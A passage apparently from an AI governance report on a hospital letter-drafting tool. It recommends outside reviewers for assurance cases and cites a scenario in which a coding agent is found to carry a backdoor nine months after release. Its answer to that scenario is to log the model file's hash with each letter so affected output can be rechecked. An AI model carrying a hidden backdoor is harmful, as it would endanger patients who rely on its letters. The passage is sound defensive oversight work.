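Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on a drone and a molecular device but have not yet studied how other people use them. They also warn that a team can make its case look strong by recording only minor defeaters. The group should therefore ask someone outside the project to add cards, especially about the contractor, because the engineers know and probably like the contractor.

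After some events, the group has to review past letters as well as future ones. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company that discovers a backdoor in its coding agent nine months after release, and nobody can tell which of the software written since then is safe. If Discharge Assistant drafts 300 letters a day, it will draft about 81,000 in nine months. The group should record the file's hash with every letter. If version 1.1 turns out to have a backdoor that version 1.0 lacked, staff can then recheck the letters that version 1.1 drafted, starting with patients who have a recorded allergy.
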